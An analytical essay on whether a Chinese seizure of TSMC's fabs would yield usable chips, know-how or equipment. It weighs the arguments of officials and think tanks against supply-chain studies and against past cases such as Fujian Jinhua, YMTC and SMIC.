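# What China would gain from capturing TSMC's engineers, know-how and equipment

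## The question and the main positions

Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) is the world's largest foundry, a company that makes chips to other companies' designs. Apple, Nvidia and AMD all depend on it. According to the Council on Foreign Relations article *Will China’s Reliance on Taiwanese Chips Prevent a War?*, TSMC made around 90 percent of leading-edge chips, the most advanced generations in mass production, in 2023. It made almost all of them in Taiwan, which China regards as its own territory and has not ruled out taking by force. Fortune's *Why chips have become the world's most contested resource* (2026) reports that senior-level war games in the United States, China and Taiwan now cover what would happen to the factories in an attack, and that American planners have looked at evacuating the engineers.

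A fab is a factory that makes chips on silicon wafers. A captured fab, here, is a TSMC fab in Taiwan that has come under Chinese control physically intact. Some serious people have said that such a fab would be worth nothing to China, and others that it would give China control of the world economy. Knowing what happens inside a fab helps explain why they disagree so widely.

### How a fab works

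Designers at a company such as Nvidia first lay out a chip's billions of transistors, the tiny switches that do the computing. They use electronic design automation (EDA) software to design the chip, check it and prepare it for manufacture. A mask maker then transfers the pattern of each layer to a mask, a plate that works rather like a stencil for light.

The fab starts with a wafer, a blank disc of very pure silicon, and builds chips on it layer by layer. A machine coats the wafer with photoresist, a light-sensitive chemical. A lithography machine then projects the mask's pattern onto the coating, and the light changes the photoresist wherever it lands. A developing chemical washes away part of the coating, and other machines etch the exposed material or deposit a new film. Inspection tools check for defects a few nanometres across. The fab repeats this cycle for each layer, and the whole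 process takes hundreds of steps and can last months. Other plants cut up the wafer, test the chips and package them.

Immersion scanners, the older type of lithography machine, print with deep ultraviolet light through a film of water. For the smallest features, fabs use machines that print with extreme ultraviolet light (EUV), which only ASML of the Netherlands sells. Energy Skeptic's *Book review of “Chip War” and the Fragility of microchips* reprints long extracts from Chris Miller's history of the industry, *Chip War* (2022), which explains how EUV machines make their light. A laser hits a falling speck of tin twice, first to warm it and then to blast it into plasma, and the machine repeats this 50,000 times a second. Each machine costs well over $100 million. ASML wanted every component to last about four years on average before it needed repair, but each machine has hundreds of thousands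 of components, so something fails sooner. ASML's staff stay on site for the machine's whole working life.

A fab without EUV machines can still make some advanced chips by multi-patterning, which means printing one layer in several passes. This costs more and causes more defects. China's largest chipmaker, SMIC, had made a 7-nanometre chip with older machines by 2022. (The nanometre figures are labels for generations and no longer measure anything on the chip.) But SMIC could not match its foreign rivals' scale or yield (the share of chips on a wafer that work).

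TSMC is famous for its high yield, which comes from process know-how. This know-how includes the recipes, settings and data for making a chip, and the unwritten skill of the people who use them. Some of those people work for TSMC's suppliers. During the pandemic, TSMC's engineers wore augmented-reality glasses so that colleagues in the Netherlands and California could work on problems with them.

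An embargo would stop all of a fab's foreign supplies at once, but the effects would appear at different times. The fab uses up chemicals every day, while parts wear out over months or years. Software updates and diagnosis matter most when something goes wrong, and new machines matter when the company wants to expand or move to the next generation.

### What there is to capture

The contents of a captured fab would keep their value for different lengths of time. Finished chips are useful immediately, until the stock runs out. Partly processed wafers are valuable only if the line that started them can finish them. The installed machines will run for as long as the fab has chemicals and servicing, which means the parts, repairs, calibration, software updates and on-site engineers that a machine's maker supplies after the sale. Documents and data do not wear out, but they describe one process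 on one set of machines. People are the hardest to classify, because an occupier can hold them without getting much work from them.

China could also use what it captured in three different ways. It could try to keep the leading-edge lines going, which is what most of the speakers below have in mind. It could settle for making older chips, of the kind that go into cars and household goods, either on TSMC's older lines or on advanced lines running below their full capability. Or it could use the fab's engineers, recipes and machines to speed up SMIC and China's own toolmakers, even if the fab never shipped another wafer. People still disagree about how far dismantling a machine helps anyone to copy it. *ASML's Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography and the Limits of Reverse Engineering in China* (Gilli, Gilli and colleagues, 2026) addresses this question, following the US Commerce Department's statement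 to ASML that it suspected an EUV machine had reached China.

An argument that rules out one of these uses may not rule out the others. The best-known sceptics discuss almost only whether China could keep the production lines running.

### The view that a captured fab is worth little

The most quoted statement comes from Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, in an interview that CNN (2022) broadcast on 31 July. "Nobody can control TSMC by force," he said. He argued that an invasion would leave TSMC's factories inoperable, because they depend on constant contact with Europe, Japan and the United States for materials, chemicals, spare parts, engineering software and diagnosis. Liu agreed when his interviewer, Fareed Zakaria, suggested that invaders would find they had taken over nothing.

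He had a good reason to say so, because his customers and shareholders were worried about a war, and Beijing would have one less motive to start one if it believed him. Taiwan's economics minister, Wang Mei-hua, endorsed his remarks the next day, the Taipei Times reported. None of this makes him wrong, and few people can have known better what the fabs consume. But he didn't say how long the fabs would take to become inoperable. A fab that kept running for two years, even poorly, would be worth much more to whoever held it than one that stopped within a week.

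Liu also made a concession that people quote less often. Zakaria asked why American and Chinese rivals could not make TSMC's chips, and Liu answered that they could, a few years later. If that is right, it puts a rough ceiling on what TSMC's present secrets could do for China's own industry: they would buy it those few years, at most. (Zakaria replied that a few years is all the difference in this business, and Liu agreed with that too.)

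In October 2022 Chen Ming-tong, the head of Taiwan's National Security Bureau, compared TSMC to a golden hen and told lawmakers that even if China got hold of it, China would not be able to lay golden eggs. Tom's Hardware set his remarks against a suggestion in a US Army journal that the answer to an invasion might be to destroy the fabs and evacuate their staff. Taiwan's government wanted neither, and could argue against both by saying that the fabs would be useless to an invader. Chen said TSMC could not continue production without equipment such as ASML's lithography machines, but a captured fab would already have those machines installed. China would lose access to new machines, and to parts and servicing for the ones it had. Without new machines, the fab would be stuck at its present generation of technology, and without parts and servicing, its existing equipment would gradually wear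 out. Neither loss would obviously stop production on the first day.

David Sacks, a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations (not the technology investor who has advised President Trump), developed the argument further in CFR's 2023 *Threatening to Destroy TSMC Is Unnecessary and Counterproductive*. The United States could make the fabs inoperable without attacking them, he wrote, by barring American companies from supporting them. China would then be unable to maintain the equipment it captured, let alone keep up with competitors. Sacks wanted to dissuade Washington from threatening to bomb the fabs, and that case is much easier to make if an embargo would also disable them.

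To support his case, Sacks quotes *Chip War*'s claim that nobody can produce advanced semiconductors without machinery from three American toolmakers, Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA. The quotation is accurate, but it comes from the part of the book about American export restrictions and concerns the equipment a chipmaker has to buy, which TSMC already has. Sacks's case therefore depends on his own point about maintenance, for which he offers no figures.

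Miller discusses seizure directly in his book's last chapter, "The Taiwan Dilemma" (title as given in AmCham Taiwan's *All Eyes on the Global Semiconductor Industry*, 2023). He writes that it has never been realistic to think Chinese forces could invade and "straightforwardly seize" the fabs. They would soon find that crucial materials, and software updates for irreplaceable tools, had to come from the United States, Japan and other countries. They would probably not catch all the employees, and if they did, a handful of angry engineers could sabotage the whole operation. The passage is short, and the word "straightforwardly" limits its claim. Miller doesn't estimate how long a captured fab would run, how much it would produce or what China would learn from it, either there or in his magazine version of the argument (Miller, *The Chips That Make Taiwan the Center of the World*). People who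 cite him for the view that the fabs would be worthless go beyond what he wrote. The passage also fits the thesis he is advancing, that a few choke points govern the industry.

Defense Priorities, a think tank that wants the United States to take on fewer military commitments, went furthest in arguing that China would gain little. Its 2022 analysis called the captured industry "a hollow prize". It argued that the fighting might well damage the fabs, that an occupier would struggle to keep TSMC's engineers and absorb what they know, and that production could not last without foreign inputs. Even if production did continue, it said, competitors would soon overtake the captured fabs. The conclusion suits the organisation, since the United States would have less reason to go to war over an industry that China could not use.

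The best authority for this view is more cautious than the view itself. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which reports to Congress, judged in 2021 that an uncontrolled shutdown would damage machines that might take months or years to repair or replace, and that embargoes could leave Beijing with advanced plants "but without the resources needed to operate them in the immediate term". That forecast covers only the immediate term, and plants that are of little use to China after two years may be useful after ten. The wider argument from dependence has nonetheless lasted well. *The Chain of Peace* (Pham and Scholten, 2026) opens with the idea that a Dutch lithography machine, rather than aircraft carriers or nuclear arsenals, may deter the next war over Taiwan.

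### Whether the engineers would work

Eric Breckenfeld, then director of technology policy at the Semiconductor Industry Association, reached a similar conclusion with an argument that barely depends on an embargo. In a 2022 conversation published as ChinaTalk's *What Happens Without Taiwan's Chips?*, he said Ukraine's land would still have value without its people because of its farmland and natural gas, whereas Taiwan's value is its workforce. He thought factories would be easier to rebuild than a corps of engineers, which would take a generation to retrain. In his view, if the engineers could not perform because they were living under occupation, Taiwan would lose almost all its value in the supply chain. China could destroy TSMC's capabilities, he said, but it could own them only by winning over the engineers. He also doubted that ASML would keep sending people to help.

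His association represents American chip companies, which benefit when politicians think skilled workers and a friendly supply chain are the things worth paying for. That interest doesn't settle whether his argument is right. Hassan Khan, who holds a doctorate in engineering and public policy and had no evident stake in the answer, accepted most of the argument but qualified it. He said that many Taiwanese staff would find it very difficult to leave, and that some might in effect be captive. Those who could leave would more often be suppliers' foreign employees, who would take their expertise to fabs in other countries.

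An occupier might well find TSMC's own engineers still in Taiwan and the toolmakers' engineers gone. Whether TSMC's engineers could then run a fab depends on how much they can do without the toolmakers' engineers and how hard they are willing to work. Breckenfeld assumes that unwilling people will not perform, which is plausible for work at TSMC's standard of yield. It is less obviously true of making older chips, where a production line can tolerate less careful work, or of teaching. An engineer who withholds full effort from a new employer may still answer questions, and the occupier could find some of the answers in documents.

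### The view that capture has real value

Robert O'Brien, national security adviser in Donald Trump's first administration, has given the broadest warning. He said in November 2022 that if China took Taiwan's chip factories intact, it would have a monopoly over chips greater than OPEC's over oil (quoted in Army Technology's *US Won’t Let China Take Taiwan Chip Makers*). The following March, in Semafor's *The U.S. would destroy Taiwan’s chip plants if China invades* (2023), he said that controlling the plants would let China "control the world economy", and that the United States and its allies would never allow it. Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defence, made a narrower claim in 2021, that America might go from two generations ahead in chips to two behind if China absorbed Taiwan. Defense Priorities quotes this claim in order to rebut it.

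O'Brien was defending the idea that the United States would destroy the fabs first, which assumes that they would be valuable to China. He did not explain, in either set of remarks, how the plants would keep running. His comparison with OPEC depends on this, because a cartel's power comes from being able to sell or withhold its product. If the captured fabs stood idle, the rest of the world would lose its chips, which would be a disaster, but the same would happen if the fabs were destroyed, and Beijing would have nothing to bargain with. The monopoly is also less complete than it was, because TSMC is investing in ten plants in the United States. *Don't let Taiwan's silicon shield become a US silicon trap* (Goldstein, 2026) puts the investment at $250 billion, citing the New York Times.

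In June 2022 a Chinese economist argued publicly that "we must seize TSMC" if the West imposed sanctions on China like those on Russia. This was one economist's opinion, not evidence of a plan, and the economist didn't explain how the company would run afterwards.

Yadav and Reason, writing for the Bristol AI Safety Centre, give the fullest treatment of what China would gain in artificial intelligence. They worry about states competing to build dangerous systems, so a large Chinese gain is the outcome that would matter most to them. They argue that control of TSMC's capacity could lift the limits that scarce computing power sets on Chinese AI models and might put China ahead of the United States. This would require skilled people, including engineers from both TSMC and ASML, to be available and willing to work, and key inputs to keep arriving. Liu, Sacks and Breckenfeld say these same conditions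 would fail, so the Bristol analysis hardly contradicts the sceptics.

The real disagreement comes later in the same report. Yadav and Reason expect sanctions to follow an invasion but doubt that governments could sustain them, given what a break with China would cost everybody. They note that Turkey, Saudi Arabia and Thailand never joined the sanctions on Russia. This is weak evidence about chip supplies, because none of those countries makes lithography machines or photoresist, and an embargo on a captured fab needs only a few governments to cooperate. Their doubt about evacuation is more persuasive. Evacuating a selected few of TSMC's roughly 73,000 staff would hurt China only if specialists from firms such as SMIC could not replace them, and nobody has shown that they couldn't.

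They also argue that China could train advanced models on older chips if the state were willing to pay for it, at a cost they estimate at up to 10 or 20 times that of using the newest ones. The gain from captured output is therefore only what it adds to the chips China can already make or buy, which is less than TSMC's full output.

### A purchase under pressure

All of this assumes an invasion, but *Silicon Hegemon* (Collins and Erickson, 2023), a paper for Rice University's Baker Institute, describes a scenario in which China tries to gain control of TSMC without one. Chinese forces begin live-fire exercises around Taiwan in May 2027. Xi Jinping personally assures TSMC's main suppliers and customers that their shipments are safe. Other shipping stops as insurers warn vessels away, and TSMC's market value falls from $700 billion to $300 billion. On 1 August, the heads of SMIC and of China's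 state chip fund call TSMC's chairman and offer to buy 51 percent of the company. The exercises will end if he and the government in Taipei accept.

If China acquired TSMC through a sale rather than by force, the fabs would be undamaged, no production line would have shut down in disorder, and the staff would still be at work. Most important, the suppliers would not have left. Collins and Erickson think it "very plausible" that American allies, and powerful interests inside the United States, would refuse to cut off a Chinese-owned TSMC because their own economies would suffer so badly. Beijing would then have access to all three kinds of value, including continued leading-edge output. Collins and Erickson call the scenario improbable. They wrote it to win support for precautions, including a "golden share" that would let Taiwan's government veto a sale.

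Miller considers a similar sequence, in which China starts with customs checks on ships and ends by demanding that TSMC make chips for Huawei or send key people and know-how to the mainland. He thinks Beijing could conceivably gain control of the only fabs able to make the chips the world depends on. But he expects the United States and Japan to respond with new limits on exports of machinery and materials, whereas Collins and Erickson expect hesitation. Knowing how a fab works does not settle this political disagreement. Collins and Erickson remain unsure what would follow an invasion. Writing with Matt Pottinger, a former US deputy national security adviser, they leave open whether Beijing would revive the fabs or Western sanctions would keep them idle (Erickson, Collins and Pottinger 2024).

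Even a peaceful purchase would not guarantee the engineers' effort. Collins and Erickson observe that it is much harder to force people to do something well than to frighten them out of doing it. Workers might refuse to work for the new owners or secretly damage equipment. Many executives are American citizens or have children who are, and could be reluctant to stay. Collins and Erickson write that even a little "quiet quitting" might devastate output, because TSMC's lead depends on everyone doing slightly more than the job requires.

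## Supply-chain studies of what a captured fab would need from abroad

People who call a captured fab worthless usually rely on studies of where the chip industry buys its inputs. Defense Priorities, for example, cites *The Semiconductor Supply Chain* (Khan, Mann and Peterson, 2021), a brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). The brief estimates how much of a chip's final value each segment of the industry adds, then divides each segment among countries by where companies are headquartered. In 2019, American companies accounted for 39 percent of the total value, Taiwanese companies for 12 percent and Chinese companies for 6 percent. If China had absorbed Taiwan's entire chip industry that year, its share would have risen to 18 percent, and companies from the United States, South Korea, Japan and Europe would still have held 80 percent.

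But an input's value is a poor guide to whether a fab can do without it. EDA software added only 1.5 percent of the total value, and the world spent only about $3.3 billion on photoresist, yet every advanced chip requires both. So Khan and colleagues also listed chokepoints, which are items that advanced production needs and that only the United States and its allies make. The most serious for China were EUV machines and immersion scanners, followed by items such as inspection tools, advanced photoresists and EDA.

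Jacob Feldgoise and Hanna Dohmen updated the equipment figures to 2024 in CSET's *Inside Beijing's Chipmaking Offensive* (2025). They found that Chinese toolmakers had gained ground in six categories but almost none in lithography. *Mapping the Semiconductor Supply Chain* (2023), from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, traces the movement of chips and machines around the Indo-Pacific and covers in more detail what toolmakers do after a sale.

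None of these studies examines a captured fab. The CSET and CSIS maps measure dependence on foreign suppliers, mostly for China's existing chipmakers. CSIS's *Taiwan's Semiconductor Dominance* (2022) discusses an invasion, but as a loss of chips to everyone else. Defense Priorities extends the argument from dependence to a captured fab, as do Liu and Sacks. The maps do not test that inference, because they count what chipmakers buy and not what a fab has in stock.

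### ASML's servicing

ASML sells all the world's EUV machines and about 90 percent of its immersion scanners, according to *The Lithography Loophole* (Fedasiuk and Torres, 2026), a report for the American Enterprise Institute. ASML's servicing keeps the machines accurate, so that each layer of a chip lines up with the one below.

The most specific published estimate of what would happen without ASML's maintenance concerns immersion scanners in China. CNAS's *The Export Control Loophole Fueling China's Chip Production* (2025) quotes one unnamed expert as saying that the machines need maintenance by ASML about every six months. It concludes that a cut-off would "significantly degrade" China's scanners within a year, though this does not mean they would stop working. The report recommends that governments ban the servicing, and the case for a ban is stronger if the machines decay fast. It says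 only ASML can provide the maintenance, while Fedasiuk and Torres, who also want a ban, write more cautiously that ASML "often" provides it.

EUV machines seem to be much more fragile. People familiar with them told Bloomberg in 2024, in a report that the Bangkok Post carried, that the machines quickly stop working without ASML's spare parts, but did not say how quickly. According to the same report, ASML offers some customers, including TSMC, joint contracts under which the customer does part of the routine maintenance. TSMC's staff could therefore do some of the work, as long as they had parts and were willing. The South China Morning Post's *TSMC and ASML can remotely disable chip-making equipment* (2024) repeated Bloomberg's main finding, also from unnamed sources, that the two companies could shut down the EUV machines remotely if China invaded.

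China has no substitute for an EUV machine beyond a reported prototype. Its main lithography company, SMEE, had 4 percent of the 2024 market for i-line machines, which are several generations older than immersion scanners. According to CNAS, SMIC is testing an immersion scanner from a Chinese start-up, Yuliangsheng. But a captured fab would need new machines less than spare parts and people who could fit them. China already has some of those people for immersion scanners, because its chipmakers run several hundred deep ultraviolet machines, but it has no comparable experience with EUV.

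If the EUV machines failed but the immersion scanners kept working, the fab could fall back on multi-patterning, much as SMIC does to make its best chips. Fedasiuk and Torres estimate that Chinese fabs use one and a half to two times as many immersion-scanner hours per wafer as TSMC, which also uses EUV machines. At that rate, a TSMC line with the same number of immersion scanners would process half to two-thirds as many wafers, and fewer of the chips on them would work. The line would also need new masks and recipes.

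### How often the parts fail

In *Chris Miller, historian and author of "Chip War"*, a 2023 interview with the blogger Noah Smith, Miller said that a machine with hundreds of thousands of components basically never works if each one breaks down once a year. Suppose an EUV machine has 100,000 parts and each fails, on average, once in 30 years. About 3,300 parts would then fail every year, or nine a day.

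ASML's target of about four years between repairs would be far worse, at 68 failures a day. A machine that needed 68 repairs a day couldn't print chips, and TSMC's machines print them around the clock, so this simple calculation must be wrong. Most parts must last much longer than the target, or fail without stopping the machine. Khan and colleagues mention 40,000 bolts and 2 kilometres of hosing, which presumably cause few stoppages. The failures that do stop the machine must come from a much smaller number of parts.

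If each machine had, say, 1,000 parts that each wore out after four years, it would need about five replacements a week. An occupier without new parts could take used ones from other machines. The Stimson Center's *Semiconductors and Taiwan’s “Silicon Shield”* (2022) quotes an informal industry estimate that TSMC would have about a hundred EUV machines by the end of that year. Shutting down half of them would give each of the others one used set of parts, with about half its life left on average. Output would immediately fall by half, but the remaining machines might run much longer.

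This assumes that somebody can identify the failed part, replace it and realign the machine. ASML's engineers do much of that work now, and Miller says the ASML staff on site are critical to running the machines. But his reliability argument was about why China would struggle to build copies, whereas ASML and its customers have already made the captured machines reliable enough for mass production. His argument shows that a captured machine would decline without support, but not when it would stop working.

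### Servicing by the American toolmakers

Outside lithography, most of the work on a wafer is done by machines that deposit material, etch, polish or inspect. Feldgoise and Dohmen found that American companies made 61 percent of world sales of deposition tools in 2024, 59 percent of dry etching tools and 60 percent of polishing tools. Their share was much higher in some types of deposition, including 86 percent in physical vapour deposition, which coats wafers with metals. Applied Materials and Lam Research dominate these categories. KLA leads in inspection and measurement tools, which Khan and colleagues rank among the most essential equipment after lithography.

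Customers paid Lam alone more than $2 billion for servicing in 2021, according to CSIS. None of the CSET or CSIS studies estimates how soon losing such servicing would affect a fab. A large fab has many etching and deposition machines working in parallel, so capacity would probably fall gradually as individual machines broke down, with the worst shortages in whatever type the fab had fewest of. Losing inspection tools could do harm out of proportion to their number, because the fab might keep processing defective wafers for weeks before anyone discovered that the chips didn't work.

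Chinese toolmakers have made more progress in etching, deposition and polishing than in lithography. By 2021, TSMC was using etching machines from the Chinese company AMEC in its 7- and 5-nanometre lines, though not for the finest features. An occupier would therefore find some machines in the fab whose maker is nearby in China. Chinese companies had 11 percent of the world market for dry etching tools in 2024, up from about 2 percent in 2019. Tom's Hardware, citing the Taiwanese trade paper DigiTimes, reports that domestic tools made up about 35 percent of the equipment in Chinese fabs in 2025, up from 25 percent the year before. DigiTimes puts the domestic share in lithography at around 18 percent, which is hard to reconcile with CSET's figures unless it includes related equipment.

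Chinese toolmakers have gained ground mostly in tools for older chips. They still had less than 1 percent of the market for atomic layer deposition, which builds films one layer of atoms at a time and which the most advanced chips require. If a Lam etcher broke, a Chinese part would not necessarily fit it. If the occupier replaced the whole machine with a Chinese one, its engineers would have to redo the recipe for that step and check that the chips still worked. That might take a while with TSMC's process engineers, and it could take much longer without them.

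The American government could stop this servicing without anyone's agreement, which is one reason Sacks gives it so much weight. CSIS's *Clues to the U.S.-Dutch-Japanese Semiconductor Export Controls Deal* describes American equipment as essential to nearly every chip factory in China. Stopping ASML is more complicated. A bill before Congress, the MATCH Act, would press allied governments to stop sales and servicing of the most important tools in China, and would eventually have Washington act alone if they refused. CSIS's *New Momentum, Old Problems* says the bill raises serious questions for relations with European allies. The allies have not yet agreed to stop these sales and servicing, though an invasion would presumably make them more willing.

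### Photoresists and other chemicals

Japanese companies had 90 percent of the photoresist market in 2019. A fab needs fresh photoresist for every layer it prints and cannot reuse what it washes off, so printing stops when the supply runs out. Of the four inputs, a lack of photoresist would most clearly halt a production line rather than just slow it down.

A photoresist works only with the type of lithography it was made for, so a fab cannot substitute one kind for another. Khan and colleagues found no Chinese company making photoresist for EUV machines. The best Chinese product then on sale suited chips of 150 nanometres and above, and companies such as Nata were developing versions for immersion scanners that might reach 28 nanometres. In 2023, CSIS still rated China's ability to make advanced photoresists as limited, despite heavy investment. The Japanese government also has unusually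 direct control over part of the supply. *The Latest News In Lithography* (Lapedus) reports that a state-backed fund bought JSR, a leading producer, in 2023. JSR had earlier acquired Inpria, which makes a metal-based photoresist for EUV machines.

Foreign suppliers are less dominant in other materials. China mines much of the raw material used in deposition, and Chinese companies already sell gases, acids and other fab chemicals, mostly of lower grades. Anji, a Chinese company, had about 4 percent of the market for wafer-polishing slurry. Blank wafers would be a harder problem. Nearly all advanced fabs use 300-millimetre wafers, and in 2018 Chinese producers could supply only 12 percent of the wafers of that size that China's own fabs needed. An occupier might also capture GlobalWafers, a large Taiwanese wafer maker.

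An occupier might be able to get enough photoresist for older chips from Chinese and Taiwanese sources, with some loss of yield. But no Chinese company is known to sell a photoresist that could keep an EUV line running for long.

### Design software and the software for printing

American companies had 96 percent of the EDA market in 2019. CSIS, which counted differently, found that three firms, Synopsys, Cadence and Mentor Graphics, had 70 percent in 2021. Mentor is American but belongs to Siemens of Germany. These market shares are the most lopsided for any input except EUV machines, but dependence on EDA would probably matter least to a fab in its first year under occupation.

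Once a design is finished and its masks exist, a fab can keep printing the chip without EDA. TSMC makes its own masks, and a captured fab would hold those for Nvidia's and Apple's current products. The occupier could therefore print more of those chips, if everything else worked.

The fab would also need software to control the machines, move wafers between them, and analyse defects. Copies already installed would keep running unless a licence expired or somebody locked them, but the toolmakers would stop fixing faults. If a mask wore out or got damaged, the workshop could make another from the pattern data on file, using mask-writing machines that come mainly from Japan. A new design would need EDA and then a mask-preparation program, which adjusts the pattern so that it prints correctly. Khan and colleagues describe EDA only as a design tool, so their 96 percent figure does not indicate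 who supplies mask-preparation programs.

The loss of EDA software would therefore matter when China wanted TSMC's fabs to make Chinese-designed chips. Huawei's engineers would have to rework chips designed for SMIC's process before TSMC's fabs could make them. In 2021, China's leading EDA company, Empyrean, could handle a complete design only for certain analogue and mixed-signal chips, and most Chinese programs did not support processes at 14 nanometres or below. Huawei said in 2023 that it had tools for 14 nanometres.

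Capture might help China with electronic design automation (EDA) software. TSMC gives Synopsys and Cadence early access to the details of each new process, while Chinese companies get them later or incomplete, and Khan and colleagues name this as a reason Chinese software lags. An occupier could give Empyrean, a Chinese EDA company, all of these details. Supplying the programmers would be harder, because China's EDA companies had about 300 engineers in total, while Synopsys had more than 5,000.

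### The wafers already in the line

A captured fab would contain thousands of partly finished wafers. According to the Stimson Center, a wafer spends a dozen or more weeks in an advanced fab, going through as many as 700 steps on machines that run day and night. CSIS puts the whole production process, including testing, at four to six months. If no more supplies arrived, the occupier could finish these wafers only if the stock of chemicals and parts lasted through the remaining weeks of work.

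If each wafer spends 12 weeks on a fab's line and uses chemicals evenly along the way, the line holds 12 weeks' worth of wafers at any moment, and on average they are halfway through. Finishing them all without starting any more would take half of 12 weeks' normal supplies, or six weeks' worth. Finishing only the half nearest completion would take about a week and a half's worth. With less than six weeks' stock of any essential chemical, the fab could finish only some of the wafers on the line. A 12-week stock would be enough to finish them all and make another six weeks' worth of new ones.

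So the claim that China would get only the wafers in process is right only if TSMC holds about six weeks' supply of its scarcest chemical. The CSET and CSIS studies don't give TSMC's stocks of photoresist or spare parts. CSIS notes that big chipmakers stockpiled neon, a gas that lithography lasers need, after Russia first attacked Ukraine in 2014, but it gives no quantities. The calculation also assumes that the power stays on, the staff come to work, and nobody interrupts the line halfway through a step.

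These studies also don't count how many of TSMC's wafers are for AI chips, so one can estimate only the number of AI chips per wafer, not the total. A wafer has room for about 60 AI chips of around 800 square millimetres each. If half of them worked, every 10,000 finished wafers would yield 300,000 working chips. Fedasiuk and Torres report that Huawei is aiming for 1.6 million processor chips in 2026, made with a less advanced process. Matching that number would take about 53,000 wafers.

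A one-off haul of this kind can be valuable. According to Fedasiuk and Torres, most of the roughly 800,000 AI accelerators that Huawei reportedly shipped in 2025 used chips from a stock that TSMC had made before sanctions took effect. But turning a bare chip into an accelerator requires advanced packaging and fast memory, and Fedasiuk and Torres count both as bottlenecks for China. Even if an occupier found Taiwan's packaging plants intact, it might still be short of memory.

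### Chokepoints and war

Drawing on the study of war, Pham and Scholten argued in a journal article this year that trade still discourages countries from fighting, but that the effect now depends less on how much they trade than on whether the goods sit at chokepoints nobody can replace. They concede that if TSMC could run entirely on Taiwanese inputs, the incentives would favour an invasion, because China could seize the fabs and leap to the frontier "in one stroke". In their view, TSMC's reliance on foreign suppliers makes an attack self-defeating.

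Pham and Scholten's finding may be right about what restrains governments, but they set out to explain whether states fight, so it can't settle how much a captured fab would produce. Leaders might hold back because they believed a captured fab would stop within days, even if it would actually run for a year. Pham and Scholten also write that foundries like TSMC's cannot operate without ASML's machines, but they don't distinguish between lacking the machines and losing ASML's support for them. How much the loss of support matters depends on the stock of parts and the skill of the remaining staff.

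The supply-chain maps also don't show how long a fab could run without foreign supplies. Feldgoise and Dohmen warn that market share is a lagging indicator, unsuitable for judging what a particular company can do. It is even less suited to judging how long a fab could keep running. A fab cut off by a supplier with 90 percent of the market might stop within a week or only after a year, depending on how much stock it keeps. When American officials designed the October 2022 export controls to cut SMIC off from spare parts and maintenance, they had good figures for who supplied its machines but had to guess how long the machines would run without that support. An interview in The Wire China points out that SMIC's later 7-nanometre phone chip for Huawei called that guess into question.

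## What happened when chipmakers lost foreign suppliers

Several chipmakers have lost foreign machines, engineers, chemicals or software, sometimes with only days of warning. Because nobody has captured a leading-edge fab, their experience is the nearest thing to a test of Mark Liu's claim that TSMC's fabs would become inoperable.

### Machines and the engineers who look after them

Fujian Jinhua is the case that best supports the sceptics. The state-backed company spent billions of dollars on a plant to make DRAM, the working memory in computers and phones. It got its manufacturing process from the Taiwanese chipmaker UMC, and American prosecutors said part of that process belonged to Micron, an American rival. At the end of October 2018 the US Commerce Department barred American companies from supplying Jinhua without a licence. American toolmakers pulled out their engineers within days,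 and UMC suspended its work on the project. Jinhua had been preparing for mass production, but by early 2019 the line had stopped. Chris Miller has said the ban put the company out of business.

That was roughly true for a few years, but Jinhua survived. In 2024 an American judge acquitted it of stealing Micron's secrets, and according to press reports that year, it was selling older types of memory at low prices. So the ban set Jinhua back several years and ended its chance of catching up with Micron.

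Jinhua had never made a product in volume when it lost the toolmakers' engineers and UMC's engineers at the same time. It still needed the toolmakers' engineers to get the machines working together and UMC's to get the process working on them, so a stock of spare parts would hardly have helped. A captured TSMC line would already be past that stage, so Jinhua's collapse is better evidence of how hard it is to start a line than of how hard it is to keep one running.

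YMTC, which makes flash memory in Wuhan, is a better test because its fab was already shipping chips. In October 2022, new U.S. rules barred American companies and citizens from supporting Chinese production of more advanced flash. Again the toolmakers' staff left within days. YMTC has not said how many spare parts it held. TrendForce, a Taiwanese market research firm, predicted that YMTC might have to leave the advanced flash market by 2024.

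YMTC's first fab kept running after its American equipment suppliers left, which is evidence against the view that a fab can't survive without its toolmakers. The company reportedly laid off about a tenth of its staff, delayed equipping its second fab and spent far more than planned on replacing American equipment. But by early 2025 it was selling a new generation of flash memory with more layers than the one it had been making when the suppliers left.

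Flash makers such as YMTC add capacity mostly by stacking more layers, which depends on etching and deposition, where Chinese toolmakers are strongest. YMTC also kept its Japanese chemicals and Dutch lithography machines. Its case therefore shows only that a working fab can keep running after losing American toolmakers' support if it has money, time and all its other suppliers.

SMIC is the company most often cited as proof that China can manage without foreign help. The United States restricted its supplies in December 2020 and tightened the rules in 2022, yet SMIC has kept making 7-nanometre chips by multi-patterning. Such a chip needs more than 80 lithography steps, according to Fedasiuk and Torres, and SMIC has to double or quadruple the exposures for the dozen or so most critical layers. They cite estimates that SMIC's 5-nanometre process costs 40 to 50 percent more than TSMC's and that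 as few as 20 percent of the chips it produces work.

An occupier whose EUV machines had failed could expect something similar, perhaps with better yields if TSMC's engineers cooperated. But SMIC has had help that an occupier would not get. Tom's Hardware's *China is squeezing more life out of ASML's older DUV tools* describes rules that let ASML do basic maintenance on immersion scanners in China but not make upgrades that would materially improve their performance. Even the American restrictions had gaps. SemiAnalysis' *Fab Whack-a-Mole* gives the example of an etching chamber that Lam could not ship to China from its American factories but could legally sell from Malaysia to an advanced Chinese fab, even a blacklisted one, as long as no Americans took part.

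SMIC therefore shows what a fab can do without EUV machines. It has never had to show what a fab can do without ASML.

### Chemicals

Photoresist looked like the input most likely to stop a production line, and in 2019 Japan came close to testing this on Samsung and SK Hynix, the two big South Korean memory makers. During a dispute over forced labour in the Second World War, Japan began requiring a separate licence for each shipment of three materials to South Korea: photoresist for EUV machines; hydrogen fluoride, which fabs use to etch and clean wafers; and a third material that mattered mainly for display screens. A licence could take up to 90 days, and press reports said the companies had enough stock for between a few weeks and three months.

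Japan's exports of hydrogen fluoride to South Korea fell to zero that August, but neither company reported a halt in production. Japan had approved a first shipment of photoresist within about five weeks, and Samsung found more at a Belgian plant part-owned by JSR. South Korean firms learned to make high-purity hydrogen fluoride themselves, and by 2020 the country was importing over 80% less of it from Japan than in 2018. Japan lifted the controls in March 2023.

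Chipmakers adapted easily to the controls on hydrogen fluoride, but the controls on photoresist didn't last long enough to show whether chipmakers could adapt there too. Stocks of photoresist covered the gap until licences arrived, and the alternative supply came from a Japanese company's partner in Belgium, a friendly country. If a captured fab were under embargo, the Belgian plant would presumably stop selling to it too.

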